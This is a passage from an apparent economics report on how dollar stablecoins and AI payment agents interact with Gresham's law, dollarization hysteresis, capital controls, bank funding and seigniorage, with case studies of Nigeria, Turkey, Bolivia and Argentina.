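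Suppose the Lagos trader's agent holds 1,000 units each of two dollar tokens, Safe and Risky. Over the next year, Safe's issuer has a 0.1 percent chance of failing and Risky's issuer has a 2 percent chance. If either issuer fails, its holders recover 60 cents per token. A token the agent keeps for the year has an expected value of 1 − p × (1 − r) dollars, where p is the chance of failure and r is the amount recovered, in dollars. That is 99.96 cents for Safe and 99.2 cents for Risky.

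The agent must now pay $1,000 for computing. If the seller has to accept every dollar token at par, or exactly one dollar, the agent should spend Risky. It then keeps tokens worth $999.60 instead of $992, a gain of $7.60. The seller's agent has the same reason to pass Risky on. Agents save Safe and make most payments in Risky, as in Gresham's law. A marketplace would have the same effect, even without a legal tender law, if it listed prices in "dollars" and credited all dollar tokens equally.

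If the seller's agent can quote separate prices, it asks for 1,000.40 Safe or 1,008.06 Risky, which have the same expected value. The buyer's agent no longer gains by choosing Risky, so both tokens can circulate, with Risky at a discount of about three quarters of a cent per token. In x402, which counts in millionths of a dollar, a one-cent query could cost 10,000 units of Safe or 10,077 of Risky.

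For such a small sale, however, the difference is less than a hundredth of a cent, while the network fee on Base was 0.12 cents. A seller may find it simpler to refuse Risky. Rolnick and Weber's point about small coins therefore applies here, but with the opposite result, because sellers who can refuse an overvalued token drive out the bad money, whereas shoppers kept undervalued pennies at home.

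Speed also affects the choice. A year has 8,760 hours, so an agent that passes Risky on within an hour bears about one part in 9,000 of the yearly risk. In calm times, it has little reason to prefer one token over the other. But if bad news raises the chance that Risky's issuer will fail by tomorrow to 20 percent, the token's expected value falls to 92 cents. Under a par rule, every holder then tries to spend Risky at once, and sellers must either stop selling or raise their price from $1,000 to about $1,087 for everyone. Anyone who paid that price in Safe would overpay, so holders stop spending it. With separate prices, Risky falls to about 92 cents or sellers refuse it, and prices in Safe need not change. Even widely used tokens can fall below par, as USDC did in March 2023.

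People melted or exported fine coins because the metal could be worth more than the face value. A safe token, by contrast, is worth about a dollar at most, so its holders can only save or redeem it. Prices remain in dollars whichever token drives out the other.

Gresham's law and Thiers' law may both apply to competition between dollar tokens and naira, which could displace a state's money. Suppose Nigeria required sellers to accept 1,000 naira in place of a dollar while the market rate was 1,500. An agent with both monies would pay in naira and keep its dollars. At a free exchange rate, Thiers' law would favor dollars only if the naira lost value fast enough for sellers to refuse it. Agents' ability to pay in dollars would not by itself give sellers a reason to refuse naira.

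### Why central banks care about singleness

The BIS argues in its 2026 report that money works because people accept it with "no questions asked". A payee who has to examine each token's issuer also has to worry that the payer has kept the better tokens and is handing over the worst. Economists call this problem adverse selection, and the seller in the example of Safe and Risky faces it. Singleness removes the problem because a payee can exchange any claim in the currency for central bank money at par.

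A rule that merely forced sellers to treat Safe and Risky alike would create the conditions for Gresham's law. The BIS instead wants to make the claims equally good through settlement in central bank money, supervision of issuers and emergency lending to solvent banks. If two claims have the same value, the payer gains nothing by choosing between them.

The BIS argues that small departures from par can matter even when payees can adjust their prices, because people accept money when they expect others to accept it. In a crisis, each refusal gives the next seller a reason to refuse, so a discount of a fraction of a cent can grow suddenly. Software can look up a token's latest price instantly, which weakens the case for singleness in calm times, but it can't tell from that price whether the issuer's assets will be enough to back the token tomorrow.

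The BIS unsurprisingly prefers central bank money, since central banks own it, but its own account of history includes a private solution. From 1825 to 1858, the Suffolk Bank of Boston ran a clearing system for New England's many private banknotes, judging their quality and stamping the notes of failed banks in red ink. The system had some success, but the BIS concludes from the bank's large profits that such clearing is a natural monopoly. A private clearinghouse for tokens might likewise bring them closer to par but also give one company great power over all the others.

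Stablecoins have no such common system, and a token on one blockchain is not even interchangeable with the same issuer's token on another. The BIS acknowledges that most departures from par have so far been moderate.

### The case for redemption rights and full reserves

Issuers can reply that a token can stay at par without a central bank account if holders can redeem it and the issuer has a dollar of sound assets for every token. Suppose Risky falls to 99 cents. A trader can buy a million tokens for $990,000 and redeem them for $1 million, and such purchases push the price back up. With a fee of 0.1 percent, a five-day wait and interest at 4 percent a year, redemption costs about 0.15 percent. The price should stay within about 0.15 cents of a dollar, as long as traders trust the issuer to pay.

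Full reserves also change the two-token example, which assumed that holders would recover only 60 cents. If the issuer held short-term government debt and token holders had first claim on it, they might recover 99 cents. A 2 percent chance of failure would then cost them 0.02 cents per token instead of 0.8, and agents would have little reason to prefer Safe. The law increasingly requires such protection. The BIS finds that the rules in the European Union, Hong Kong, Japan, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States, some of them still proposals, all call for redemption at par and full backing. Hong Kong also requires issuers to hold extra assets, and the American law strengthens holders' claim on the reserves if the issuer goes bankrupt.

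These protections do more to help holders eventually recover their money than to help them spend it today. An issuer with enough assets may still be unable to sell them as fast as holders want their money back, and an agent that must pay a supplier today has to accept the market price for its holdings.

The Bank of England's proposal for widely used sterling tokens addresses this weakness by making the promise of par firmer. Issuers would redeem tokens on the same day and keep at least 40 percent of their backing in a central bank account that pays no interest. The Bank is also considering whether to lend to them in a crisis. If the other 60 percent of the backing earned 4 percent, an issuer would make £24 a year on £1,000 of tokens instead of £40, losing two fifths of its seigniorage.

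## Dollarization: why people change currency and seldom change back

Thiers' law explains why people abandon a failing currency, but not what they do once it recovers. Many Latin Americans who moved into dollars during the inflations of the 1980s still held them a decade after prices had stabilized. Economists call this hysteresis, the persistence of a change after its cause has gone. The cost and trouble of changing money may explain part of it, and payment agents could reduce both.

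### Paying in dollars and saving in dollars

Dollarization is the use of a foreign currency, often the dollar, for saving, paying or setting prices inside a country. Duffy, Nikitin and Smith, in *Dollarization Traps*, quote the economist Guillermo Calvo, whose definition covers all three of these functions of money, "in particular, store of value". He reserved the term currency substitution for "the use of foreign currency as a means of exchange". Saving in a foreign currency is called asset substitution. A Bolivian shopkeeper takes part in currency substitution when she accepts dollars for a refrigerator, and in asset substitution when she keeps her savings in a dollar account, even if she sells only in bolivianos.

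Paying in dollars and saving in dollars have different causes. Levy Yeyati (2021), in *Financial dollarization and de-dollarization in the new millennium*, points out that inflation should push people to pay in dollars, because peso cash earns no interest, but need not push them to save in dollars. If inflation and the interest on peso deposits both rise by 20 percentage points, depositors lose nothing and only people holding peso cash are worse off. Savers care more about whether interest will keep up with inflation and how much the exchange rate may move.

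Most measured dollarization has been saving in dollars, partly because saving is easier to measure. Banks report dollar deposits, but dollar cash seldom leaves a record, so the usual index divides foreign-currency deposits by a country's total stock of cash and deposits. Feige, Šošić and colleagues (2002), in *Unofficial Dollarization in Latin America*, estimated dollar cash holdings from the reports people must file with US customs when they carry or ship more than $10,000 across the border. They put dollar cash in Argentina in 1997–98 at $1,478 per person, compared with $374 worth of pesos. An informal survey by US officials suggested only $698, which shows how rough such figures are.

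Even when dollar cash was included, asset substitution was still greater than currency substitution in Bolivia, Peru and Uruguay, but not in the other Latin American countries in the sample. This comparison probably understates saving in dollars, because it treats all dollar cash as money for payments. Duffy and colleagues observe that people in Latin America and Eastern Europe kept billions of dollars "under the mattress".

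### The band in which nobody switches

Guidotti and Rodríguez (1992), in *Dollarization in Latin America*, explain why dollarization persists by the cost of switching transactions from one currency to another. In their model, people compare this cost with the inflation differential, or domestic inflation minus inflation in the foreign currency. The cost creates a band of differentials within which nobody has a reason to switch. The local currency gradually disappears when the differential is above this band, and people return to it when the differential is below the band.

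This simplified example is not from their paper. Suppose a woman holds a balance of 1,000 for a year and would pay 100 to change it into dollars. Each percentage point by which domestic inflation exceeds dollar inflation costs her 10 a year, so she gains by switching only if the gap is more than 10 points. If changing back also costs 100, she returns only when domestic inflation is more than 10 points below dollar inflation. With dollar inflation at 3 percent, domestic prices would have to fall by more than 7 percent a year. Cutting domestic inflation from 40 percent to 5 percent would therefore remove her reason to switch to dollars, but would not bring her back if she had already switched.

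If switching costs 1 instead of 100, the band shrinks to 0.1 points on either side. She then leaves when domestic inflation is above 3.1 percent and returns when it is below 2.9 percent.

The example ignores interest and assumes that she must recover the cost within a year. Over a different period, the yearly differential she needs is the cost divided by the balance and by the number of years she holds it. At a cost of 100, she needs just over 2 points to justify switching savings that she will keep for five years, and 120 points for money that she needs for next month's rent. This may help explain why, as Duffy and colleagues report, people usually start saving in a foreign currency before they pay in it.

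### Uribe's model of learning to use dollars

The band is based on a cost of switching that stays the same whatever other people do. Uribe dropped this assumption in *Hysteresis in a simple model of currency substitution* (1997; working paper 1995). In his model, using dollars becomes cheaper as a country gains experience with them.

People in the model can buy each good with pesos or dollars. Paying in pesos costs them the inflation rate, because pesos lose value before they spend them, while dollar prices are stable. Paying in dollars involves an extra cost, which is higher for some goods than for others. People use dollars for every good on which this extra cost is below the inflation rate. The cost falls as the whole country accumulates experience with dollars, which Uribe calls "dollarization capital". Experience changes over time as follows:

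Next period's experience = (1 − δ) × this period's experience + F(share of goods that people buy with dollars)

Here δ is the fraction of experience that people lose each period, and F is the experience they gain by using dollars. Each person who pays in dollars makes it slightly cheaper for everyone else to do the same, which economists call a network effect.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that paying in dollars adds 30 percent to the cost of even the easiest purchase in a country where people have no experience using them, but only 5 percent in a country where people have long experience. At 15 percent inflation, people in the inexperienced country use only pesos, while people in the experienced country buy some goods with dollars. If they learn as much from these purchases as they forget, they will keep using dollars indefinitely. The same inflation rate can therefore lead to two lasting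 outcomes, called stable steady states.

When inflation is below 30 percent but above some lower rate, say 10 percent, a country can settle into either of two stable states. In one, people use only pesos and have no experience with dollars. In the other, they use dollars, and the higher inflation is, the more experience they have with them. A country whose experience is above a tipping point gains more until it reaches the dollar state, and a country below that point loses experience until it uses only pesos. The tipping point falls as inflation rises and reaches zero at 30 percent, where people would start using dollars even without experience. Below the lower rate, only the peso state is stable.

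Suppose inflation jumps from 15 to 40 percent in a country with no experience of using dollars. People begin to use dollars, and the country moves up the graph. If the government brings inflation back to 15 percent before the country passes the dashed line, dollars disappear again. If it acts later, the country settles on the upper line and goes on using dollars, even though inflation is back at 15 percent. The government also earns less seigniorage, because people hold fewer pesos.

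To reverse this, the government must keep inflation below 10 percent until people have forgotten enough for the country to fall below the dashed line. Inflation can then return to 15 percent without bringing dollars back. Unlike in the example of the band, domestic inflation never has to be lower than dollar inflation, because paying in dollars still costs extra.

In Guidotti and Rodríguez's model, the local currency disappears if the differential stays above the band, whereas in Uribe's, people keep using it for some goods. Uribe's prediction fits history better, since domestic currencies have usually stayed in use through long periods of high inflation. But his model has two steady states at the same inflation rate only if people learn quickly, forget slowly and benefit a lot from each other's experience. He did not estimate from data how strong these effects are.

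### Hysteresis in Argentina, Bolivia and Peru

Feige and colleagues looked for a tipping point in Argentina. Dollar cash and deposits reached about 25 percent of all money in the early 1980s and fell after a stabilization plan in 1985. Their share rose again, fell briefly after another plan in August 1988, and jumped to 76 percent by early 1990 as the austral, the currency the peso replaced in 1992, collapsed. The share stayed around 70 percent through the 1990s, even though the exchange rate was stable for years.

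They fitted these data to a model by the economist Nienke Oomes, in which a buyer and a seller who prefer different currencies must pay to convert. The estimated tipping point was about 35 percent, and the high steady state was about 65 percent. This would explain why dollarization receded after 1985 but not after 1990. Removing the high steady state would have required the peso to appreciate by 35 percent, and the appreciation to last until dollarization fell below the tipping point. Such a sharp appreciation would have made Argentine exports much more expensive abroad.

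The 35 percent estimate is fragile. It comes from one country, and the paper's own tests showed that the model's errors were correlated over time, which can bias such estimates. The model also includes people's memory of the worst past depreciation, and Feige and colleagues acknowledge that it cannot clearly separate network effects from other causes of hysteresis.

Fernández Tellería, in *Dollarization Hysteresis, Network Externalities and the “Past Legacy” Effect*, describes what happened when Bolivia and Peru tried to end dollarization by banning dollar deposits. Bolivia banned them in 1982, but people continued to use dollar cash through the hyperinflation of 1984–85. After the government lifted the ban in 1985, dollars soon made up a larger share of deposits than before the ban. From 1993 the share stayed at about 96 percent for several years, even though inflation had by then been low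 for most of a decade. Peru's ban lasted from 1985 to 1990 and caused large capital outflows. When it ended, the dollar share rose sharply and did not peak until 1999.

Fernández Tellería also applied Oomes's model to Bolivia and found that the memory of past crises had a strong effect on dollarization. The evidence for network effects was weaker, because it depended heavily on how that memory shaped people's expectations about the exchange rate.

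Duffy and colleagues raise a more basic objection, that network models explain why people keep paying in dollars but not why they keep saving in them. A saver who keeps $5,000 in a drawer gains little from other people's use of dollars. In many of these countries, the law also required shops to accept only domestic currency.

Other explanations apply better to savings. People may expect another crisis, even after years of stability. They may also see dollars as the safer asset if domestic inflation is less predictable than the real exchange rate (the exchange rate adjusted for prices in both countries). Duffy and colleagues propose a third explanation, in which high inflation leaves a country with too little capital to support an efficient financial system. Investment at home then earns no more than dollars do, so when inflation falls, people add to their dollars instead of investing in local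 businesses. They escape this trap only if inflation falls below a threshold.

Cheaper conversion would weaken the network effect in payments, but it would do little to reduce people's fear of another crisis and nothing to improve the financial system.

### Countries that reversed dollarization

In *Addicted to Dollars*, Reinhart, Rogoff and Savastano (2003) looked for large and lasting reversals of dollarization in 85 countries from 1980 to 2001. They counted a reversal only if foreign-currency deposits fell by at least 20 percentage points as a share of broad money, to below 20 percent, and stayed below that level. Only Israel, Mexico, Pakistan and Poland met these conditions.

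Mexico in 1982 and Pakistan in 1998 forced holders of foreign-currency deposits to convert them to domestic currency at a rate far worse than the market's. In the two years after Mexico's conversion, capital flight nearly doubled and bank credit to the private sector fell by almost half. Israel and Poland avoided serious economic harm. In late 1985 Israel required people to leave foreign-currency deposits in the bank for a year, which made these deposits less attractive than other savings protected from inflation. In Poland, savers could earn very high real interest rates in domestic currency. Both governments were also bringing inflation down by holding the exchange rate steady.

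Lowering inflation often did not reverse dollarization. Reinhart and colleagues examined 17 countries that cut inflation from at least 40 percent to single digits. More than half ended the period at least as dollarized as they began it, according to a broad index that also counted foreign debt.

Countries have had more success reducing dollarization since 2000. Levy Yeyati counts 76 countries where foreign currency made up at least 10 percent of deposits in 2000, and finds that 53 of them later reduced that share. Most of the reductions were modest, and 40 of the 53 were below 20 percentage points.

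Bolivia, which had looked like a clear case of hysteresis, had the largest fall. The dollar share of its deposits fell from 93.3 percent in 2002 to 13.8 percent in 2019. Inflation averaged about 5 percent from 2004 to 2019, and the government made dollar banking more expensive. Banks had to hold larger reserves against dollar deposits and more capital against dollar loans, and a tax on financial transactions eventually applied only to foreign-currency accounts.

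The central bank also raised the cost of switching by widening the gap between its buying and selling prices for a dollar, from one Bolivian cent before 1999 to ten cents by April 2006. At the later exchange rate of 6.91 bolivianos, ten Bolivian cents is about 1.4 percent of a dollar's price. The bank wanted to discourage people from receiving wages in dollars that they would have to convert to spend. A statistical study that Levy Yeyati cites found that both the tax and the wider gap contributed to the reversal.

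Bolivia also benefited from a lucky boom in gas exports, which led people to expect the boliviano to gain value. Levy Yeyati considers this expectation important in bringing savings back. He warned in 2021 that Bolivia's defense of its fixed exchange rate was sharply reducing its reserves and could undo the gains. Levy Yeyati is not a neutral judge, since his theory of dollarization grew out of an IMF mission that had recommended a wider gap to Bolivia in 1998, but the fall in dollar deposits is too large to doubt.

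Peru also reduced dollarization without another ban, through steadier monetary policy, measures to have prices stated in local currency and favorable conditions abroad. The dollar share of its demand deposits, which people use for payments, fell by 28.1 percentage points between 1999 and 2018.

In most countries, savings returned to domestic currency more readily than payments did. Across 21 countries with data for those years, the average foreign-currency share fell from 55.6 to 37.4 percent for fixed-term deposits, but only from 38.2 to 33.9 percent for demand deposits. This fits Uribe's account, in which network effects keep people paying in foreign currency, but demand deposits also contain savings and the data omit cash.

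### What cheaper switching by software could change

All this evidence comes from people and firms that switched currencies without AI agents making their payments. No study here tests whether agents would make dollarization more or less persistent, so the effects below are inferences from the models and the historical cases.

Cheap conversion narrows the band. An agent that manages the Lagos trader's savings and can switch currencies at a cost of 0.1 percent would have reason to leave the naira over a small difference in expected returns, and to return after a small improvement. Flight could begin earlier, but a government that restored the value of its currency would not need deflation to bring savings back.

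The narrower band matters much less for money an agent is about to spend. If the agent receives naira and pays a supplier an hour later, changing currency at a cost of even 1 per 1,000 is worthwhile only if the yearly differential is at least about 876 percentage points. Inflation would thus have to be extreme before agents changed such short-lived balances. The currency the supplier asks for would matter far more.

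Cheap conversion should also weaken the network effect in Oomes's model. Suppose 80 percent of sellers want dollars and conversion costs 5 percent. A buyer who holds dollars must convert for one purchase in five, at an average cost of 1 percent, while a buyer who holds pesos pays 4 percent on average. The buyer would hold pesos only if the peso were likely to gain more than 3 percent against the dollar before the purchase. If conversion cost 0.1 percent, an expected gain of just over 0.06 percent would be enough. This example leaves out taxes on currency exchange and the risk that the state confiscates dollars, both of which the model includes. At that lower conversion cost, other people's choice of currency would hardly affect which one the buyer holds. The Lagos trader could keep its money in naira until its agent paid a seller in dollars.

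Past cases give some reason to doubt that easier conversion would lead people back to their own currency. A study by Costa Rica's central bank, summarized by Levy Yeyati, lists the low cost of converting colones into dollars among the reasons dollarization persisted there, even though inflation was moderate and the country had not had repeated financial crises. Bolivia reversed dollarization while making conversion more expensive. Neither case isolates the effect of conversion costs, but both suggest that when people distrust their currency, cheap conversion mainly helps them abandon it. An agent acting for someone who expects another crisis would hold dollars even when current inflation alone did not justify it.

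Network effects could also survive in wallets, payment protocols and sellers' default settings. Nearly every seller in the main x402 catalog asks for USDC. Even if buyers' agents can convert currencies at almost no cost, sellers have no reason to switch their prices to naira or reais, so they could keep pricing in dollars after buyers have moved their savings back into local currency. A seller that wanted to switch might have to update its accounts and contracts as well as its payment software.

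In Uribe's model, a country's return to its own currency depends on people losing their experience with dollars, and software may also slow that loss. He considers a version in which experience never fades. Once a country passes the tipping point in that version, people use dollars for more and more goods until dollars drive out the domestic currency. Low inflation can interrupt this process, but it resumes where it left off when inflation rises again. A wallet's support for dollar tokens is closer to this case than a shopkeeper's memory is, because the support remains until someone removes it. But support for the domestic currency can last just as long, which would make it easier to return.

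Some of the switching cost would move from converting currency to changing the agent's mandate. Suppose the Lagos trader limits its agent to USDC during a naira crisis. The agent would keep paying in dollars after the naira recovered, however cheap conversion had become, until someone at the firm changed the mandate.

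## Stablecoins and the spread of the dollar abroad

People outside the United States bought dollar tokens for years before payment agents began to use them. Those purchases are the best available evidence of how the tokens affect weaker currencies, although much of the buying has more to do with crypto trading than with escaping those currencies.

### Market size and main uses

Stablecoins in circulation were worth $283.62 billion on 27 November 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Aptos Leads Weekly Chain Gains as Stablecoin Capitalization Reaches $283.62 Billion* (2026). The BIS had counted about $320 billion at the end of May. CoinLab's *Stablecoin supply is down $20.8B in 2026, first annual drop since 2023* (2026) attributes much of the year's decline to November. On 12 November, Tether's USDT ($175.65 billion) and Circle's USDC ($69.89 billion) made up about 85 percent of the value of all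 dollar tokens (EconoTimes' *Dollar Stablecoin Supply Falls $14.86 Billion Over 30 Days* (2026)).

The BIS finds that dollar tokens make up 99.4 percent of the value of stablecoins backed by ordinary financial assets. Even in the European Union, the dollar token USDC accounts for more than 95 percent of the observable value of the tokens that EU law treats as electronic money, and euro tokens for about 1 percent (EconoTimes' *Stablecoins Exceed $305 Billion* (2026)).

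Most stablecoin activity is crypto trading, and saving by people in countries with weak currencies is a smaller use. The BIS cites an estimate of $28 trillion in transfers during 2025, but this includes transfers between wallets with the same owner. A stricter count from Visa data comes to about $390 billion a year, or 1.4 percent of the larger figure. *The Monetary Order of the AI Age* (Agarwala, 2026) reports that a similar gross total for 2024 surpassed Visa and Mastercard combined. This comparison is misleading because most token transfers, unlike most card payments, are not purchases.

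### What drives purchases, and what they do to exchange rates

*Stablecoin flows and spillovers to FX markets* (Aldasoro, Beltran and Grinberg, 2026) uses daily prices and flows from 64 crypto exchanges between January 2021 and November 2025, covering four dollar stablecoins and 27 state currencies. More than 70 percent of net inflows to the stablecoins came from currencies other than the dollar.

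They also measured the price gap between two ways of buying a token with lira. A buyer can purchase the token directly on an exchange, or first buy dollars in the ordinary currency market and then use them to buy the token. Both routes would cost the same if traders could move freely between the two markets. The table shows the gap for USDT.

| Currency | Exchanges in the sample | Daily trading, April–June 2025 | Average price gap | Largest price gap |
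|---|---|---|---|---|
| South Korean won | 4 | $123.7 million | 2.5% | 10.5% |
| Euro | 15 | $123.3 million | 0.3% | 2.2% |
| Turkish lira | 6 | $77.1 million | 1.1% | 21.0% |
| Brazilian real | 10 | $16.0 million | 0.8% | 3.8% |
| Argentine peso | 2 | $2.6 million | 1.1% | 14.8% |
| Nigerian naira | 2 | $0.04 million | 4.5% | 24.4% |

The won and the euro alone account for about 62 percent of the non-dollar trading in the full sample. Neither currency is collapsing, so a large non-dollar share is not evidence that people are fleeing inflation.

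Instability does matter elsewhere. The BIS measured token inflows relative to the size of each economy from 2019 to 2023 and found they were larger where inflation averaged at least 5 percent over five years or the government had a poor credit rating. The same conditions have long encouraged people to open dollar bank accounts.

It is harder to show that token purchases weaken a currency, because people also buy tokens when they already expect the currency to fall. Aldasoro and colleagues address this by using unexpected changes in token demand in other countries. Some traders operate in several currencies with limited capital. If demand for tokens falls in Korea, they may shift their business to Turkey, which changes token flows there for reasons unrelated to the lira. The study removes worldwide shocks and uses the remaining variation to estimate the effect of flows on prices.

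An extra net inflow equal to 1 percent of the market for a token in a given currency widens the price gap by about 0.4 percentage points and weakens the currency by about 0.05 percent, or three quarters of a naira at 1,500 naira to the dollar. The inflow also makes it 0.05 to 0.1 percentage points more expensive to get dollars through currency swaps, in which two parties exchange currencies now and reverse the exchange later.

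In the study's model, the effect spreads through dealers. A dealer who sells tokens for naira ends up holding naira and has less room to take on more in the swap market. Dollars become more expensive there, so some buyers turn to the ordinary currency market and push the naira down. The daily effect estimated from data is small, at 0.05 percent, but a simulation with the model suggests that it could be several times larger in a crisis, when losses have used up the dealers' capital.

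### Token purchases and capital controls

A government can restrict dollar accounts by instructing its banks, but it has less control over a wallet when only the owner holds the key. The BIS finds that foreign-currency deposits are lower in countries that require approval for them, but that token inflows in 2022 and 2023 were about the same in countries with and without restrictions on cross-border token use.

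This does not prove that the restrictions failed, because governments are most likely to impose them where many people want to leave the currency, and inflows there might have been much higher without restrictions. The BIS accepts that controls help somewhat, especially when they stop local exchanges from handling unapproved tokens. But users can still trade directly with each other, and few of those trades appear in exchange data.

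### Nigeria and Turkey

Most Nigerian stablecoin trade probably takes place outside the two exchanges in those data. Agarwala reports almost $22 billion in Nigerian stablecoin transactions and says that 12 percent of the population uses the tokens for payments and savings. Spread over a year, $22 billion is about $60 million a day, some 1,500 times what the two exchanges recorded. The totals cover different periods and measure different things, but definitions alone are unlikely to explain so large a gap.

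The average naira price gap of 4.5 percent therefore comes from a very thin market, and many Nigerians may pay less. The figure is cautious in one respect, because Aldasoro and colleagues compared token prices with the parallel exchange rate, the rate that people without access to official dollars face. If tokens cost that much more, a buyer pays an extra $45 for $1,000 of them. A saver holding them for a year would need naira inflation to exceed dollar inflation by about 4.5 points to recover that extra cost. The saver pays this premium for access to dollars that a bank may not provide.

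Turkey has a much deeper market. Agarwala puts the country's cross-border stablecoin payments at more than $63 billion in 2024, the largest in the world relative to the size of the economy. The six exchanges in the table traded $77 million a day, or $28 billion a year, so they capture a substantial part of the activity. The median price gap was only 0.7 percent, so on an ordinary day a Turkish saver could buy tokens at close to the market exchange rate. At its widest, the gap reached 21 percent.

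Stablecoins may also displace different currencies in the two countries. Turkish banks offer dollar accounts, so some tokens there probably replace dollars that savers already held. This takes funding from Turkish banks but does not reduce lira holdings. In Nigeria, where people have at times had to get dollars at a parallel rate, a token is more likely to replace naira. None of these studies measures what buyers held before, so nobody can calculate how much local money tokens have displaced.

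### The cost of sending tokens across borders

If tokens were a much cheaper way to send money abroad, people could adopt them even if they trusted their own currency. The Bank of Italy measured the cost in *Are Stablecoins Efficient for Remittances?* by transferring 200 USDC along each of ten routes between Italy and five other countries (PYMNTS's *Italy's Central Bank Finds Stablecoins Still Can't Beat Traditional Payments* (2026)). Its researchers counted every cost from the sender's bank account to the recipient's.

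The total cost of a stablecoin remittance ranged from 0.30 to 8.96 percent, or from 60 cents to $17.92 on $200, and the researchers found no systematic cost advantage over traditional services (Payment Expert's *Bank of Italy finds no systematic cost advantage for stablecoin remittances* (2026)). The blockchain transfer was cheap, and most of the expense came from converting ordinary money into tokens and back, through trading fees, exchange spreads and bank withdrawals. The money arrived quickly in countries with a good instant-payment system but could take two business days elsewhere.

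The study covers only ten routes and one small amount, which is too little to rank payment services worldwide, and a fixed fee takes a larger share of $200 than of $20,000. Any bank would also find it hard to undercut the cheapest token transfer. But the study does show that a blockchain fee of a fraction of a cent is a poor guide to the cost of a whole payment.

The expense of conversion can also encourage dollarization, because someone who receives tokens and spends them as tokens avoids both conversions. If the São Paulo data seller would lose 5 percent by changing its four dollars into reais, it has a reason to keep them for the next time it buys computing.

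### What a country loses when a deposit becomes a token

Suppose the Lagos trader uses 15 million naira from its bank account to buy $10,000 of USDC from a dealer. The trader's bank transfers the naira to the dealer's account, so the total deposited in Nigerian banks does not change.

The dealer now needs dollars to replace the tokens. If a Nigerian exporter sells the dollars, the exporter receives the 15 million naira and total deposits again stay the same, although the naira may have to weaken before the exporter agrees to sell. The central bank can prevent that fall by selling the dealer $10,000 from its foreign reserves instead. Its reserves then shrink, and because the dealer pays it in naira, Nigerian banks lose 15 million naira of deposits and an equal amount of their balances at the central bank.

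**Bank funding.** Even when total deposits hold steady, the bank that lost the trader's money must attract other funds. The BIS expects such banks to offer more for deposits, charge more for loans and hold more assets they can sell quickly. Small firms may suffer most, because they often borrow from small banks. *Stablecoins and Monetary Policy Transmission*, by Altavilla, Boucinha and colleagues, finds in confidential data on euro-area banks that stablecoin adoption draws money out of retail deposits. This is better evidence than a balance-sheet example, but it comes from a region with a strong currency and large banks.

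**Seigniorage.** Suppose Nigerian banks must keep a fifth of their deposits at the central bank without interest, and naira assets earn 15 percent (both figures are invented). If deposits fall by 15 million naira, the central bank loses 3 million naira of interest-free funding and the 450,000 naira ($300) a year it earned on that money. The trader's bank also loses its profit on the rest of the deposit. Circle earns $400 a year if the assets backing its stablecoins pay 4 percent.

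**Control of interest rates.** A rise in naira rates now affects this money only by giving the trader a reason to switch back to naira. The BIS notes that dollar deposits have generally not stopped central banks from controlling inflation. Dollar debts are more dangerous. If the trader also borrows $10,000 and the naira falls from 1,500 to 2,000 per dollar, its debt grows from 15 million to 20 million naira while its Nigerian customers pay it no more than before. If many firms are in this position, the central bank may be afraid to cut rates in a recession, because a cut could weaken the currency and bankrupt them.

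Nigeria's central bank can still lend naira to a bank facing a run. But if depositors are moving into dollar tokens, they use those naira to buy dollars, so the loan adds to the pressure on the exchange rate. Depositors could always do this with banknotes or foreign accounts, but tokens let them do it from home, even when banks are closed.

### What the United States gains

The issuer often invests the trader's $10,000 in Treasury bills, which are US government debts due within a year. This helps the Treasury borrow cheaply. Agarwala reports that Tether's holdings of US government debt grew from $113 billion at the end of 2024 to $141 billion in late 2025.

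Not all of this demand is new. If Nigeria's central bank sold Treasury bills to supply the dollars, the issuer's purchases may only offset that sale. If the trader had been keeping dollar banknotes, the Federal Reserve already held government debt against them, and the United States already earned the seigniorage. The Treasury gains most when token buyers switch from other currencies and no central bank draws down its reserves to supply the dollars.

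The most widely cited estimate, from BIS research that Agarwala summarizes, is that an inflow of about $3.5 billion into stablecoins lowers the yield on three-month Treasury bills by 0.025 to 0.035 percentage points within ten days. Scaling this up to the whole present stock of stablecoins would imply that they have lowered yields by two to nearly three points. That would be wrong, because over longer periods other investors move to better-paying assets and the Treasury can issue more bills. In a model that the BIS presents, calibrated to American data, even a stock of $3 trillion lowers the yield by less than about half a point.

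The model assumes that federal debt is 122 percent of yearly output and that Treasury bills make up 18 percent of the debt. In an economy of about $30 trillion, that is $6.6 trillion of bills. By a rough calculation, a fall of 0.1 percentage points in their yield would save the government $6.6 billion a year, and a fall of half a point would save $33 billion. The larger saving would require more than ten times as many stablecoins as exist now.

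The American economy gains less than the Treasury does, because stablecoins also raise banks' funding costs and so reduce lending. With $1 trillion to $3 trillion of stablecoins outstanding, the net effect on output in the model is slightly negative. It can turn positive if foreigners hold half of them, since their money does not come out of American deposits.

When holders redeem tokens, issuers must sell bills or let them mature without buying more. Stablecoin supply fell by $14.86 billion in the thirty days to 12 November 2026, the steepest thirty-day fall since May 2022, according to EconoTimes. A government that relies on stablecoin issuers as lenders has to expect such falls.

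### The dispute over digital dollarization

The White House wants the tokens to spread. Agarwala reports that it says it supports the federal stablecoin law to increase demand for American government debt and secure the dollar's place as the world's reserve currency. Judging by the figures above, stablecoins could plausibly increase demand for the debt, but only modestly. On the second aim, Aldasoro, Frost and Ito (2026), in *The impact of stablecoins on the international monetary and financial system*, expect stablecoins at first to reinforce the existing ranking of currencies. People choose dollar tokens because the dollar is already dominant.

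European officials worry about relying on foreign companies for payments. In April 2025 Italy's economy minister, Giancarlo Giorgetti, called American stablecoin policy more dangerous than American tariffs (The Star, *Stablecoins gaining traction*, 2025). Nagel, the president of Germany's central bank, points out in his speech *The digital euro* (2026) that non-European systems handle more than two thirds of card payments in the euro area, and that 13 of its 21 countries have no national payment system. Dollar stablecoins could add to that reliance.

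Europe faces a different danger from Nigeria's. According to Nagel, euro inflation has averaged around 2 percent since the currency was introduced, so Europeans have little reason to abandon it. The tiny market share of euro tokens shows that crypto traders prefer dollars, but not that households or firms are giving up euros. Europe's more immediate risk is that a foreign company or government could interrupt its payments. Stablecoin issuers already use their power to freeze tokens. Tether has frozen about $4.2 billion of USDT since its launch, according to Agarwala.

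Governments in emerging economies fear losing the currency itself, and a number of them have restricted cross-border use of stablecoins. The clearest warning sign comes from Bolivia, where Agarwala reports that some shops began to display prices in USDT in 2025, even though the dollar's share of deposits had fallen a long way by 2019. Nobody has published a count of those shops, but pricing in tokens is a more serious change than saving in them because it affects the unit of account.

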